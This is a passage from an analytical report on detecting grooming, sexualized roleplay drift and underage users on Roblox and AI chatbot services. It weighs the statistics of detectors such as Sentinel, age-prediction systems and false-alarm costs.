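Suppose two users have each sent 20 messages with an average score of 0.1. The first user has two messages that score 1 and 18 that score 0. The standard deviation is 0.3, and the average cubed deviation is (2 × 0.9³ − 18 × 0.1³) / 20 = 0.072. Dividing by 0.3³ gives a skewness of about 2.7. The second user has ten messages that score 0 and ten that score 0.2. Half the deviations are −0.1 and half are 0.1, so their cubes cancel and the skewness is 0.

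This ranking is sensible because the first user has sent two messages that closely match the harmful examples, while the second may only have a style that slightly resembles them. But skewness falls again as risky messages become more common.

| Messages scoring 1, of 20 | Average score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.75 | −1.2 |

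Textbook skewness gives a user with one risky message a higher value than a user with 15. Roblox, however, explains that one suspicious message isn't enough to send a user to human review but a continued pattern is. The deployed system therefore presumably has other conditions for raising a flag, such as a minimum number of risky messages.

Skewness also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the first user's two messages scored 0.2 instead of 1, the skewness would still be 2.7, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change it. A user with two mildly suspicious messages can therefore have the same skewness as a user with two alarming ones.

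These properties make skewness a poor measure of sexualized drift. Suppose a detector looks at the latest 20 messages of a roleplay, and a courtship begins, with every message scoring 0.3. Skewness jumps to 4.1 at the first courtship message and then falls, reaching 0 at the tenth, which is when the cumulative sum described earlier (with k at 0.2 and an alarm level of 1) would raise its alarm. By the twentieth, all the scores in the window are identical and skewness is undefined. A skewness detector could flag the start of the courtship, but it would react just as strongly to one odd message in a harmless adventure.

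InfoQ (2025) reports that Roblox considers skewness well suited to users with different levels of activity. Two risky messages in 20 give the same skewness as 20 in 200. But if the number of risky messages stays the same, adding harmless ones raises the value. One risky message gives a skewness of 4.1 among 20 messages and 9.8 among 100, so a talkative user with one unlucky phrase could look worse than a quiet user with one.

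### What the published code adds

The documentation for Roblox's *Sentinel* code confirms that skewness is the default. It names the function but doesn't give the formula, so the deployed version may differ in detail from the textbook one. The function also has an adjustable minimum number of scores, ten by default, which probably keeps two or three messages from producing an extreme value.

The code gives a score of 0 to any message without a confident match, so a few high scores stand out against the zeros. Roblox's account of the live system instead describes filtering out messages that resemble neither index. If the first user's 18 ordinary messages were filtered out, only two identical scores would remain and the skewness would be undefined. Harmful examples are also labeled "positive" in the code but "negative" in Roblox's announcement.

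Sentinel's code favors recall over precision, and Roblox describes the system as a way to generate candidates for investigation. This tradeoff is reasonable when trained people check every flag before anything happens to the user. A chatbot operator that automatically changed the story after a flag would need either higher precision or a very mild response.

Version 2.0, released in 2026, gives operators six ways to combine scores instead of two, according to Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models*. The documented alternatives to skewness include the highest score, the average of the three highest, a high percentile, and an average that gives more weight to higher scores. In the courtship example, the average of the three highest would settle at 0.3 instead of declining as the romance continued.

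However, none of these four alternatives can exceed the highest single score, so Corll's objection to averages applies to all of them. An operator who wants to detect drift would have to add a cumulative sum to the code.

The new version also includes a tool for testing settings on an operator's own labeled data. In one test, it tried 324 combinations in less than three minutes and raised the AUC from 0.894 with the default settings to 0.996 with the best ones. With so many combinations tried, part of the improvement may be due to chance. The article doesn't mention a check on separate conversations, which would show how much of the improvement was real.

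Sentinel 2.0 can also show analysts which stored examples a message most resembled, so they can see why the system flagged a case. The explanation covers only individual messages, and analysts still have to decide whether those messages form a pattern.

### What Roblox's figures leave out

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to Sentinel's proactive detection, which it says often found them before anyone could file an abuse report.

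These figures show that Sentinel finds cases serious enough to report, but they can't be used to calculate its precision because Roblox doesn't give the number of users it flagged. The 1,200 reports could have come from 2,400 flagged users, which would mean half the flags led to a report, or from 120,000, which would mean 1% did.

There are also no figures for recall or warning latency. The 35% is a share of the cases Roblox detected by any method, so it excludes undetected cases. If Roblox detected half of all cases, Sentinel found 17.5% of the total. Finding a case before an abuse report is better than finding it afterward, but it can still be late, because many children never report anything and a report may come long after the first sexual message.

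Open Source For You puts Sentinel's share of cases at nearly 70% for the 12 months to August 7, 2026, which is newer than the 35% figure. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* also gives nearly 70%. If the other methods found cases at a constant rate, Sentinel would have had to find more than four times as many as before to raise its share from 35% to 70%. But the share would also rise if users reported less or if Roblox changed how it attributed cases.

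Roblox's voice classifier, which looks for eight kinds of rule violation in speech, has a published recall of 61% at a false positive rate of 1%. If Roblox published the same two figures for Sentinel, measured per user, outside readers could judge it far better than they can from the number of reports.

The number of reports also depends on decisions made after detection. In an April letter to US Senator Charles Grassley, Roblox (2026) responded to the clearinghouse's criticism that some of the company's reports listed several children without clearly identifying the victim. The clearinghouse had also received more public reports of one severe form of exploitation on Roblox than the company had submitted. Roblox disputed that its reports had significant quality problems. It said it had seen only totals for the public reports, and that some cases might involve nothing on its platform beyond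 a suggestion to talk elsewhere.

In a second letter to Grassley, sent in May, Roblox (2026) said it had changed its reporting threshold to reduce the number of reports that investigators couldn't act on. It had also reviewed past reports with the clearinghouse and found people listed as victims who might have been bystanders. A change in threshold can lower the number of reports even if Sentinel works as before, so comparing totals across years would be misleading. The possible errors in labeling victims also suggest that deciding who played what part in a conversation is hard even for people reading the chat log.

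### An outside test of Roblox chat

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* provides independent evidence about Roblox. The researchers recorded 336 hours of chat on public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025. Some servers were for players aged 9 and over, and others were for those aged 13 and over. Using software to read the text in the recordings, the researchers collected about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had partly masked about 4% of the messages.

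The researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, look for harm that had remained visible. On 2,000 human-labeled blocks, the model had 71% recall and 31% precision. The researchers then read samples of the blocks it had marked unsafe with high confidence.

| Label from the model | Blocks read | Harmful, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
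| Grooming | 80 | 54 |
| Sexual content | 80 | 39 |
| All nine kinds of harm | 440 | 322 |

The filter often masked explicit words but missed harm that developed over several messages, which supports reading conversations. The study can't establish the filter's miss rate, because the researchers chose samples to find different kinds of harm rather than to count them. However, the table also shows that a model that read 50 messages at a time, and was confident in its verdict, was wrong about sexual content slightly more often than it was right.

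The study's recordings captured the filter's masking on screen, but not Sentinel's referrals to analysts, which other players can't see. The study therefore doesn't test Sentinel. A small group of users kept breaking the rules after the filter had repeatedly masked their messages, and the researchers concluded that Roblox largely ignores a user's history. This is a fair inference about the filter but not about Sentinel, since analysts may have investigated some of these users later. Any such investigation would have come after the messages had reached other players.

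The researchers recommend using a slower model that can take in more context to more closely monitor users whose messages the filter has often masked. This would save computing power, because a platform with billions of messages a day can't easily have a large model reread every conversation. But it would miss anyone whose messages are all mild enough to pass the filter, and those are the people Sentinel is supposed to find.

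In January 2026, after the recordings were made, Roblox announced that users must pass a facial age check to chat, according to its response to Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Roblox also watches for behavior that doesn't fit the result, and may ask for another check if someone classed as a young child plays like a teenager or an adult.

Australia's online safety regulator found in August that adults could still contact children on Roblox despite these measures (Moon, *Roblox vows to make changes*, 2026). Roblox agreed to make children's accounts private by default and, for the first time, to accept an independent audit of its safety tools and age estimation system (Monitor, *Alarm za starše*, 2026). Such an audit could provide the precision and recall figures missing from Roblox's own announcements.

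### Scores for lines and for conversations

Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, takes a different approach from Sentinel. Tech Coalition's *New Technology to Help Companies Keep Young People Safe* describes Thorn's language model, which is trained on the language of grooming. Classifiers on top of the model label each message for signs such as talk of age, personal information, sexual material or meeting in person. The system also scores the whole conversation for grooming risk.

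A moderator can sort thousands of conversations by the overall score, then go straight to the labeled lines in the worst ones. In principle, this avoids the weakness of the 2012 competition's winning system, which would have required a moderator to read everything. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for either kind of score.

A similar pair of scores would suit roleplay. Labels on single turns could record each age cue and each step toward romance, and a score for the whole conversation could track their combined effect. But Thorn's existing labels describe what an adult says to a child, so an operator would need new ones for a chatbot that escalates on its own.

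Results from another Roblox tool, a classifier for personal information, suggest that context can help. The classifier detects both people who share such details and people who ask for them. ROOST points out that a question about someone's school contains no personal information but may still matter to a safety team. Open Source For You reports that the second version considers the surrounding conversation instead of isolated messages, and that its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.91. Roblox added new artificial training examples at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to context.

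### Age prediction in ChatGPT

The main safeguard OpenAI describes for teenagers is an estimate of the account owner's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, usage patterns over time, and the person's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the person talks about.

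Most of these signals don't depend on the wording of any message, which gives them an advantage in roleplay. A 13-year-old who plays an adult character still goes to school on weekdays, so the times when the account is active can still reflect a school schedule. The list of topics is less reliable because an adult's long story about an academy could make school look like one of the user's main interests. OpenAI doesn't explain how it separates topics in fiction from topics in the user's life.

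The estimate can change as the account's history grows. If a new estimate suggests that a user is under 18, OpenAI may move the account to the teenage version and invite the user to verify their age. Adults can verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. In January, OpenAI added that it chooses the safer version when it has too little information or isn't confident about the user's age.

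After a user passes an age check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This respects the adult's privacy and prevents repeated requests for proof, but it relies on the same person continuing to use the account. If a parent verifies an account and a child later uses it for roleplay, age prediction won't detect the change. Cues in the conversation, such as mentions of a lesson or a school night, could still reveal it if a separate system checked for them.

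ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media tested, has been the teenage version of ChatGPT since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17. Its rules forbid romantic language and roleplay, encouragement of emotional dependence, and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings.

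In principle, these rules make drift detection less necessary. If romance is forbidden from the first message, ChatGPT should decline the navigator's first compliment in the airship story, and there will be no courtship to measure. But ChatGPT has to follow the rule for hundreds of turns, and an operator can only check that it does by monitoring long conversations on teenage accounts or running tests of similar length.

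OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, have begun to include tests of how the models behave with users under 18. The tests cover sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders, violence, and age-restricted goods and services. The launch announcement describes the tests as challenging cases but gives no scores, and it doesn't mention tests of romance that develops over a long roleplay.

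The only public error rate for OpenAI's age prediction comes from secondhand reporting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. The figure appeared in coverage of OpenAI's plan to allow erotic text chats for adults, which the company postponed indefinitely in March 2026. With about 100 million weekly users under 18, a 12% error rate would place about 12 million of them in the adult version.

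A 12% miss rate means a recall of 88%, but recall is a weak measure of the system's quality without the matching false positive rate. The figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI says it continues to improve the system, so the current miss rate may be quite different.

### Exclusion at Anthropic and Character.AI

Anthropic doesn't offer a teenage version of Claude, so it bans minors instead of changing how the chatbot treats them. Anthropic explains in a December 2025 post that its classifiers flag a conversation if the user gives an age under 18. The company reviews the flag and disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor.

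This system looks for plain statements of age, the easiest cue to detect. It would catch a user who steps out of a story to say they are 14, if it can tell the user from the character, but it would find nothing in the airship story. Anthropic was also developing a classifier for subtler signs in conversation, which is much closer to the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Anthropic has since added other checks. In March 2026, Claude still relied on users to report their own age (Common Sense Media, 2026). According to Gizmodo, a new privacy policy that covers age checks is dated June 8 and takes effect on July 8. SQ Magazine reports that the policy lets Anthropic ask existing users to prove their age if there are signs that they are under 18. Users can do so with a selfie, an identity document or a credential from Yoti, an age verification company. The policy would be consistent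 with using a classifier to detect subtle signs that a user is under 18, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic has deployed one.

Claude's mobile app can also block minors before a conversation starts. Some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to developers, and Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* describes how the app uses that information to refuse access. The check doesn't depend on what the user writes, so a teenager can't get around it by playing an adult character. However, it can't detect a child who borrows an adult's phone.

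Character.AI has gone furthest by banning open-ended chat for minors. With the ban, it announced its own age model, to be used with outside verification tools such as Persona. Minors whom the model identifies can no longer have open-ended roleplays that could become sexualized.

A minor whom the age model misses gets the full adult service, so excluding minors makes the model's recall more important. Character.AI's announcement gave no recall figure. An operator could limit the harm from missed minors by continuing to look for age cues in conversations on accounts classified as adult, particularly once a story becomes romantic. The announcement did not describe combining age and content signals in this way.

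### Accounts and conversations

An account-level system estimates the user's age, which normally stays the same from one chat to the next, so it can combine months of evidence and keep its estimate between sessions. It also takes little computing power, because most of the signals are short records of activity. But it needs time to collect those signals, and its estimate describes the account's usual user, who may not be the person typing.

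A conversation-level system can respond to changes during a session, such as a child taking over a parent's account or a story turning toward courtship. It can also detect a child character in an adult's story, which an operator could miss if it relaxed every filter after verifying that the user is an adult. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* forbids sexual content about minors in any context, including fiction and roleplay, whoever the user is. It also makes developers who build products on Claude responsible for suitable safeguards, though Anthropic monitors their use for violations.

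The table applies the systems to the airship story. The outcomes are inferences from the public descriptions.

| System | What it judges | Likely result in the airship story |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | A user's recent messages | Nothing, unless the operator also scores the chatbot's side |
| Thorn's classifiers | Each message and the whole conversation | Perhaps a label on the lesson, but little sign of a predatory adult |
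| OpenAI's age prediction | The account | A possible move to the teenage version, with or without a romance |
| Anthropic's flag for stated ages | A statement, then the account | Nothing, because the child never gives an age |
| Anthropic's planned classifier | Subtle signs in conversation | A possible flag for the lesson and the phone rule |
| Character.AI's age model | The account | A possible loss of access to open-ended chat |

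Sentinel and Thorn's classifiers come closest to tracking sexualized drift, since both gather signs of sexual exploitation over many messages. But they monitor chats between people, and neither has a published test on chatbot roleplay. The public descriptions of the systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI don't include a running measure of romantic or sexual content. The companies may keep one private, partly to make it harder to evade, but outsiders can't rely on it without knowing it exists.

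Anthropic has published a similar test using real conversations about suicide and self-harm, many of which older Claude models had handled badly. Newer models had to continue these conversations from the middle, which is harder than starting afresh because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%.

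On clearly risky single requests about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately 98.7% of the time and Opus 4.1 97.2%, but in artificial conversations of several turns they scored 78% and 56%. The conversations were also harder and included ambiguous situations, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Still, an operator who had tested only single messages would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

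The same method would work for roleplay. An operator could take stories that had become romantic, have the current model continue them under the rules for teenage users, and count how often it ended the romance. Running the test from several points in each story would also show how far a romance can develop before the model stops correcting it.

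## What false alarms cost

No chatbot company appears to have published how often its age model mistakes adults for minors, so outsiders can't work out how many adults these systems restrict. But researchers have published enough about two experimental detectors to estimate roughly how many of their alarms would be wrong on a real platform.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose an operator checks N conversations with a base rate of b, using a detector with a recall of r and a false positive rate of f. The detector makes rbN correct flags and f(1 − b)N wrong ones, so

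precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

It is often easier to work with the odds that a flag is correct:

correct flags / wrong flags = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The first factor depends only on the platform and the second only on the detector. A detector with a given r/f can therefore have high precision in a test full of true cases and very low precision where they are rare.

An and colleagues tested their grooming detector, SCoRL, on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless ones. It flagged 68 of the grooming chats and 56 of the harmless ones (about 0.5%), so the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate (r/f) was about 207. Its precision was 55%, counting any alarm in a grooming chat as correct.

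An and colleagues don't calculate how often SCoRL's alarms would be correct at other base rates. If one chat in 10,000 were grooming, a million chats would include 100 grooming chats. SCoRL would flag about 99 of them, along with about 4,770 harmless chats, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct. That base rate is an assumption, but most alarms would be wrong at any rate below about one in 200. Longer chats would make this worse. At the 5% false positive rate estimated earlier for harmless 400-turn conversations, about one alarm in 500 would be correct if one chat in 10,000 were grooming.

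Zhang and colleagues tested their age detector on equal numbers of minors and adults, and 94% of its flags were correct. It wrongly flagged about 6.2% of the adults. If 5% of a platform's users were minors, the detector would flag 45 of the 50 minors and 59 of the 950 adults among every 1,000 users, so about 43% of its flags would be correct. This calculation isn't in their paper. By the same method, the share of correct flags from the direct prompt they used for comparison would fall from 83% to about 21%.

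The 43% precision may be too pessimistic, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose adults who are hard to tell from minors. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary adults, its precision would be 83%. But roleplay could raise the false positive rate, since adults who play school pupils give misleading cues. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own adult users.

### What a second check saves

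Operators can check an alarm before acting on it. Suppose a slower model rereads every chat that SCoRL flags and confirms 90% of the grooming chats and 5% of the harmless ones. The table applies these rates to the example of a million chats, with a human reviewer spending ten minutes on each confirmed chat.

| | Grooming chats flagged, of 100 | Harmless chats flagged | Correct flags | Reviewers' time |
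|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRL alone | 99 | 4,772 | 2% | 812 hours |
| With the second model | 89 | 239 | 27% | 55 hours |
| If the second model confirms half the harmless chats | 89 | 2,386 | 4% | 413 hours |

The second model cuts the reading by over 90% but also discards ten grooming chats. The last row shows the result if both models tend to make the same mistakes. This is a real risk if both read the same text, because both may mistake a sexual chat between consenting adults for grooming. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as how many other young users the person has contacted.

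Ten minutes may not be enough to review a roleplay conversation. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 253 Character.AI chat logs from 11 people aged 13 to 21 for their interview study, *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, and some logs took up to 40 minutes to read. At 40 minutes each, reviewing the alarms from SCoRL alone would take over 3,200 hours, about two years of full-time work. A detector that marks the suspicious turns can shorten the reading, but a reviewer who reads only those turns may miss context that clears the user.

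Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms on a large platform. If Roblox's 6.1 billion daily messages were split into chats of 36 messages each, a 0.5% false positive rate would produce about 800,000 false alarms a day.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. The untrained readers in Zhang and colleagues' study judged 73% of a difficult set of dialogues correctly. If reviewers were that accurate for both minors and adults, they would confirm about 33 of the 45 minors flagged in the earlier example and wrongly confirm about 16 of the 59 adults. Precision would rise from 43% to 67%, but the whole process would find only two thirds of the minors. Trained reviewers might do better, though flagged adults are likely to be hard cases.

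### Official figures from Europe

Scanning private messages for child sexual abuse is a related practice. EU privacy law normally protects messages from such scanning, but a temporary exception adopted in 2021 let messaging services do it voluntarily. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the companies' own error ratios.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
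|---|---|---|---|
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | An automatic flag on which moderators took no action |
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | A flagged file that reviewers did not confirm as abuse material |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | An item or account action that Meta later reversed |

Yubo, a social app, supplied the only figures that cover grooming, though they also include new abuse images. Google's figures are for software that compares files with known abuse material, which is much easier than interpreting a conversation.

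These ratios are the share of flags or actions that turned out to be wrong, not false positive rates. Yubo's 13% therefore corresponds to a precision of 87%, far above the 2% calculated for SCoRL. Yubo may use a strict threshold that misses many cases, or grooming may be more common among the chats it checks. Its moderators may also confirm some flags too readily. The report doesn't give the number of chats Yubo scanned or the number of cases it missed, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

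Meta's ratio is low partly because it counts only mistakes that Meta reversed after an appeal. In 2023, users appealed Meta's action on about 254,500 items, and Meta restored about 11,600 of them, or 5%. The calculation treats every decision that wasn't appealed as correct, including those where the user gave up or never understood what had happened.

The Commission itself confuses precision with the false positive rate. It describes an abuse-image classifier with 99% precision as having a false positive rate of 0.1%, but neither number can be calculated from the other without the base rate. Microsoft identified roughly one item in 370,000 as abuse material. If that were the true base rate, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 370 harmless items for every illegal one.

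The Commission also cites research in which grooming detectors reached an accuracy of 92%, but accuracy means little when true cases are rare.

### The load on the police

Nearly half of the tips that German police received from the American clearinghouse in 2024 were not relevant under German criminal law. Germany's interior ministry, federal police and commissioner against child sexual abuse counted 205,728 tips, of which 106,353 were relevant (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). A Bundestag (2025) paper gives 89,336 relevant tips for 2023, also about half of that year's total.

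The other 99,000 or so tips weren't necessarily false alarms, since some may describe conduct that is illegal in other countries, but officers still had to look at them. At ten minutes each, that would take about 16,600 hours a year, or the work of roughly ten people. Most of the tips probably concerned images.

A backlog can delay help for real victims. According to the European Commission, Swedish police ran a national operation in 2023 to deal with unprioritized reports going back to 2018. Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. The clearinghouse's grooming reports about the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024. The increase could reflect more grooming, more detection or both, but each additional report needs attention.

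The law behind the scanning lapsed in 2026. In June, Meister reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) that German police were still receiving over 10,000 tips a month, and argued that the lapse had changed nothing. The 2024 average was about 17,000 a month, so the 10,000 figure alone doesn't show that the lapse had no effect. In July, EU countries brought voluntary scanning back until 2028, with an exemption for end-to-end encrypted apps (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

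### Who pays for the mistakes

False alarms most visibly affect adults whom an age model classes as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that after OpenAI introduced age prediction, adult subscribers complained that they were stuck in the teenage version of ChatGPT. They could verify their age through Persona to leave it, but one said they would rather cancel than send a selfie. According to OpenAI's help site, OpenAI never sees the selfie or document, and Persona tells it only whether the user is an adult and deletes the data afterward. But users still have to show their face or a document to another company to correct the model's mistake.

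The article gives no count of the affected adults, and complaints on Reddit aren't enough to estimate one. If 5% of users were minors and the error rate matched Zhang and colleagues', about 59,000 adults would be affected per million users.

For adults who write lawful fiction, a false alarm at turn 300 can also spoil a story that took weeks to write, and a human reviewer may then read its most intimate scenes. The joint rule described earlier disturbs fewer of these adults because it ignores the age estimate when there is no romance to restrict. If half of the 59 wrongly flagged adults in the example were writing adventures without romance, the operator would disturb about 30 people instead of 59, though those 30 are the ones who mind most.

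A mistaken report to the police is much worse. An and colleagues warn that a false alarm in a live chat could amount to accusing an innocent person of grooming. Even if an investigation clears that person, the harm from the accusation may remain.

Scanning also intrudes on the privacy of people whose messages are never flagged. Microsoft processed 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and flagged about 32,000 of them. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, who campaigns against message scanning, argues that the EU can't justify this when the Commission admits its data are insufficient to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. The Commission replies that nothing indicates the scanning is disproportionate, and that available data show thousands of children identified and millions of images removed.

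The Commission's argument is weaker than it sounds, because Germany accounts for 19,344 of the children identified in 2024 and its figure may include cases with no connection to the internet. But Breyer's objection doesn't show that scanning fails. The poor records are a reason to measure scanning's benefit properly before making the law permanent.

The privacy question is somewhat different for a chatbot because the operator's software has to process every message to reply. The objection is mainly to further uses of the text, such as estimating the user's age, storing the cues and letting employees read the story.

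### Romance at 13 and at 16

An age detector can also do harm when it is right. If the operator bans all romance for minors, a correctly identified 16-year-old loses access to stories that many parents would allow. A crude content score may also block a question about contraception or consent because it contains sexual words, and a teenager too embarrassed to ask an adult may then get no answer.

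In their main study, Yu and colleagues had eight parents and 13 specialists in developmental psychology read excerpts from real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters, and asked what they would allow. Twelve participants considered romantic roleplay acceptable for minors under some conditions, and six rejected it entirely.

| Content | Common view among those who accepted some romance |
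|---|---|
| Crushes and flirting | Acceptable, even useful practice, at 12 or 13 |
| Kissing or suggestive themes | For older teenagers only, with some allowing it between 14 and 17 and others not before 18 |
| Sexually explicit content | Unacceptable for all minors |

Participants also thought a romance was riskier when the chatbot introduced or escalated it, or when an adult character courted a young user. Several cared more about maturity than age. Those who rejected all romance worried that an agreeable chatbot would teach false expectations, encourage dependence and make real predators' approaches seem normal.

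The sample was small and American, and the researchers didn't interview any teenagers. Still, the answers suggest that a single boundary at 18 is too coarse for mild romance. An operator who acted on these answers would have to distinguish a 13-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is harder than distinguishing minors from adults. A ban on explicit content for all minors needs only the boundary at 18.

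Parents also tended to treat a single worrying message as high risk, much as a per-message filter does, while specialists looked for repetition and escalation, as a conversation-level classifier would. The parents' approach would produce more alarms, and parents also wanted more alarms. Many asked for notifications about sex, drugs or bullying, but specialists preferred to alert parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts. One participant argued that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for their parents.

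A false alarm sent to a parent can therefore harm a teenager even if the operator does not interrupt the story. Both groups wanted alerts to explain the context and suggest how to talk about it, instead of sending a raw transcript. They also preferred that the chatbot change the plot rather than refuse outright, since a refusal might frustrate teenagers or send them elsewhere.

### What to do about uncertain ages

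OpenAI's policy is to give users the teenage version when its model's result is uncertain. The argument for this is that an adult can correct a mistake within minutes, but the exposure can't be undone once a child has read a sexual scene. This argument is strong if the restrictions are mild and the correction is easy, but weaker for adults who have no suitable document or don't trust the verification company, because for them the mistake may be permanent.

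The operator could instead verify everyone's age. It would no longer need to search conversations for clues, and a teenager couldn't pass as an adult by writing like one. In the example of 1,000 users, age prediction would lead to checks on 104 people and miss five minors. Universal verification would find those five if the check were perfect, but 891 more adults would have to prove their age. Someone who considers missing a child very harmful may accept that. Verification still wouldn't reveal that a child was using a parent's verified account.

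Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age checks for all users. The paper, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, recommends a "child flag" that parents can switch on when they set up a device. Apps would have to check for the flag and block age-restricted content for those users, so adults wouldn't have to give more personal information. Parents would also get controls they could adjust for their child, such as time limits and content filters.

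This policy produces few false alarms because it requires almost no inference, but it protects only children whose parents use it. The child in the airship story would get no protection on a phone without the flag, however often they mentioned school. Parental controls can also be unpopular with children. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 76% of children's reviews of such apps gave a single star, though children who write reviews may be more dissatisfied than most.

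An operator could use the flag and still look for age cues in other accounts, but the detector's alarms about those accounts would become less reliable as parents identified more children. If parents flagged half of the 50 minors in the example, only 25 would remain among 975 users. The detector would find 23 of them and still flag 59 adults, so its precision would fall from 43% to 28%.

### Matching the threshold to the response

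The right threshold depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Let p be the probability that the alarm is correct, B the benefit of responding to a true case, and C the harm of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C / (B + C)

The table gives thresholds for invented values of C/B. In the first three rows, the roleplay is a chaste romance and the user may be a minor. In the last row, p is the probability that one person is grooming another.

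| Response | Harm if wrong, relative to benefit if right | Respond above |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the story elsewhere | One third | 25% |
| End the romance | Equal | 50% |
| Lock the account until the user proves their age | 3 times | 75% |
| Report someone to the police | 99 times | 99% |

The age detector's precision of 43% is high enough to justify steering but too low to justify locking accounts. Steering the 104 flagged users would bring 45 units of benefit to minors and do about 20 units of harm to adults. Locking all 104 accounts would bring the same benefit on this scale but do 177 units of harm.

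More serious content lowers the threshold because it raises the benefit of stepping in. If ending an explicit story protects a minor three times as much as ending a chaste one, the threshold for ending it falls from 50% to 25%. The joint rule for age and content uses the same thresholds.

A SCoRL alarm with a 2% chance of being correct would justify little more than an automatic second check, which takes almost no resources. At 27%, it may be reasonable to have a trained person read the chat. Even Yubo's 87% would fall short of the illustrative threshold for a police report, so someone should read the conversation before reporting anyone.

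The values of B and C are moral judgments, and a parent, a novelist and a police officer would choose different ones. The probabilities have to be measured. A detector's overall precision is an average over everyone it flags, some of whom are much more likely to be minors than others, so it isn't enough to set them. Zhang and colleagues' system gives each user a confidence score that ranks minors above adults well. But a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance that the user is a minor, so an operator would have to check the scores against users of known age before using them as probabilities.

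Zhang and colleagues advise against taking serious action automatically on the detector's output alone, and they recommend human review and an appeal for uncertain cases. An appeal lowers C because it shortens the harm of a mistake, so an operator that can correct errors quickly and privately can reasonably act on weaker evidence.
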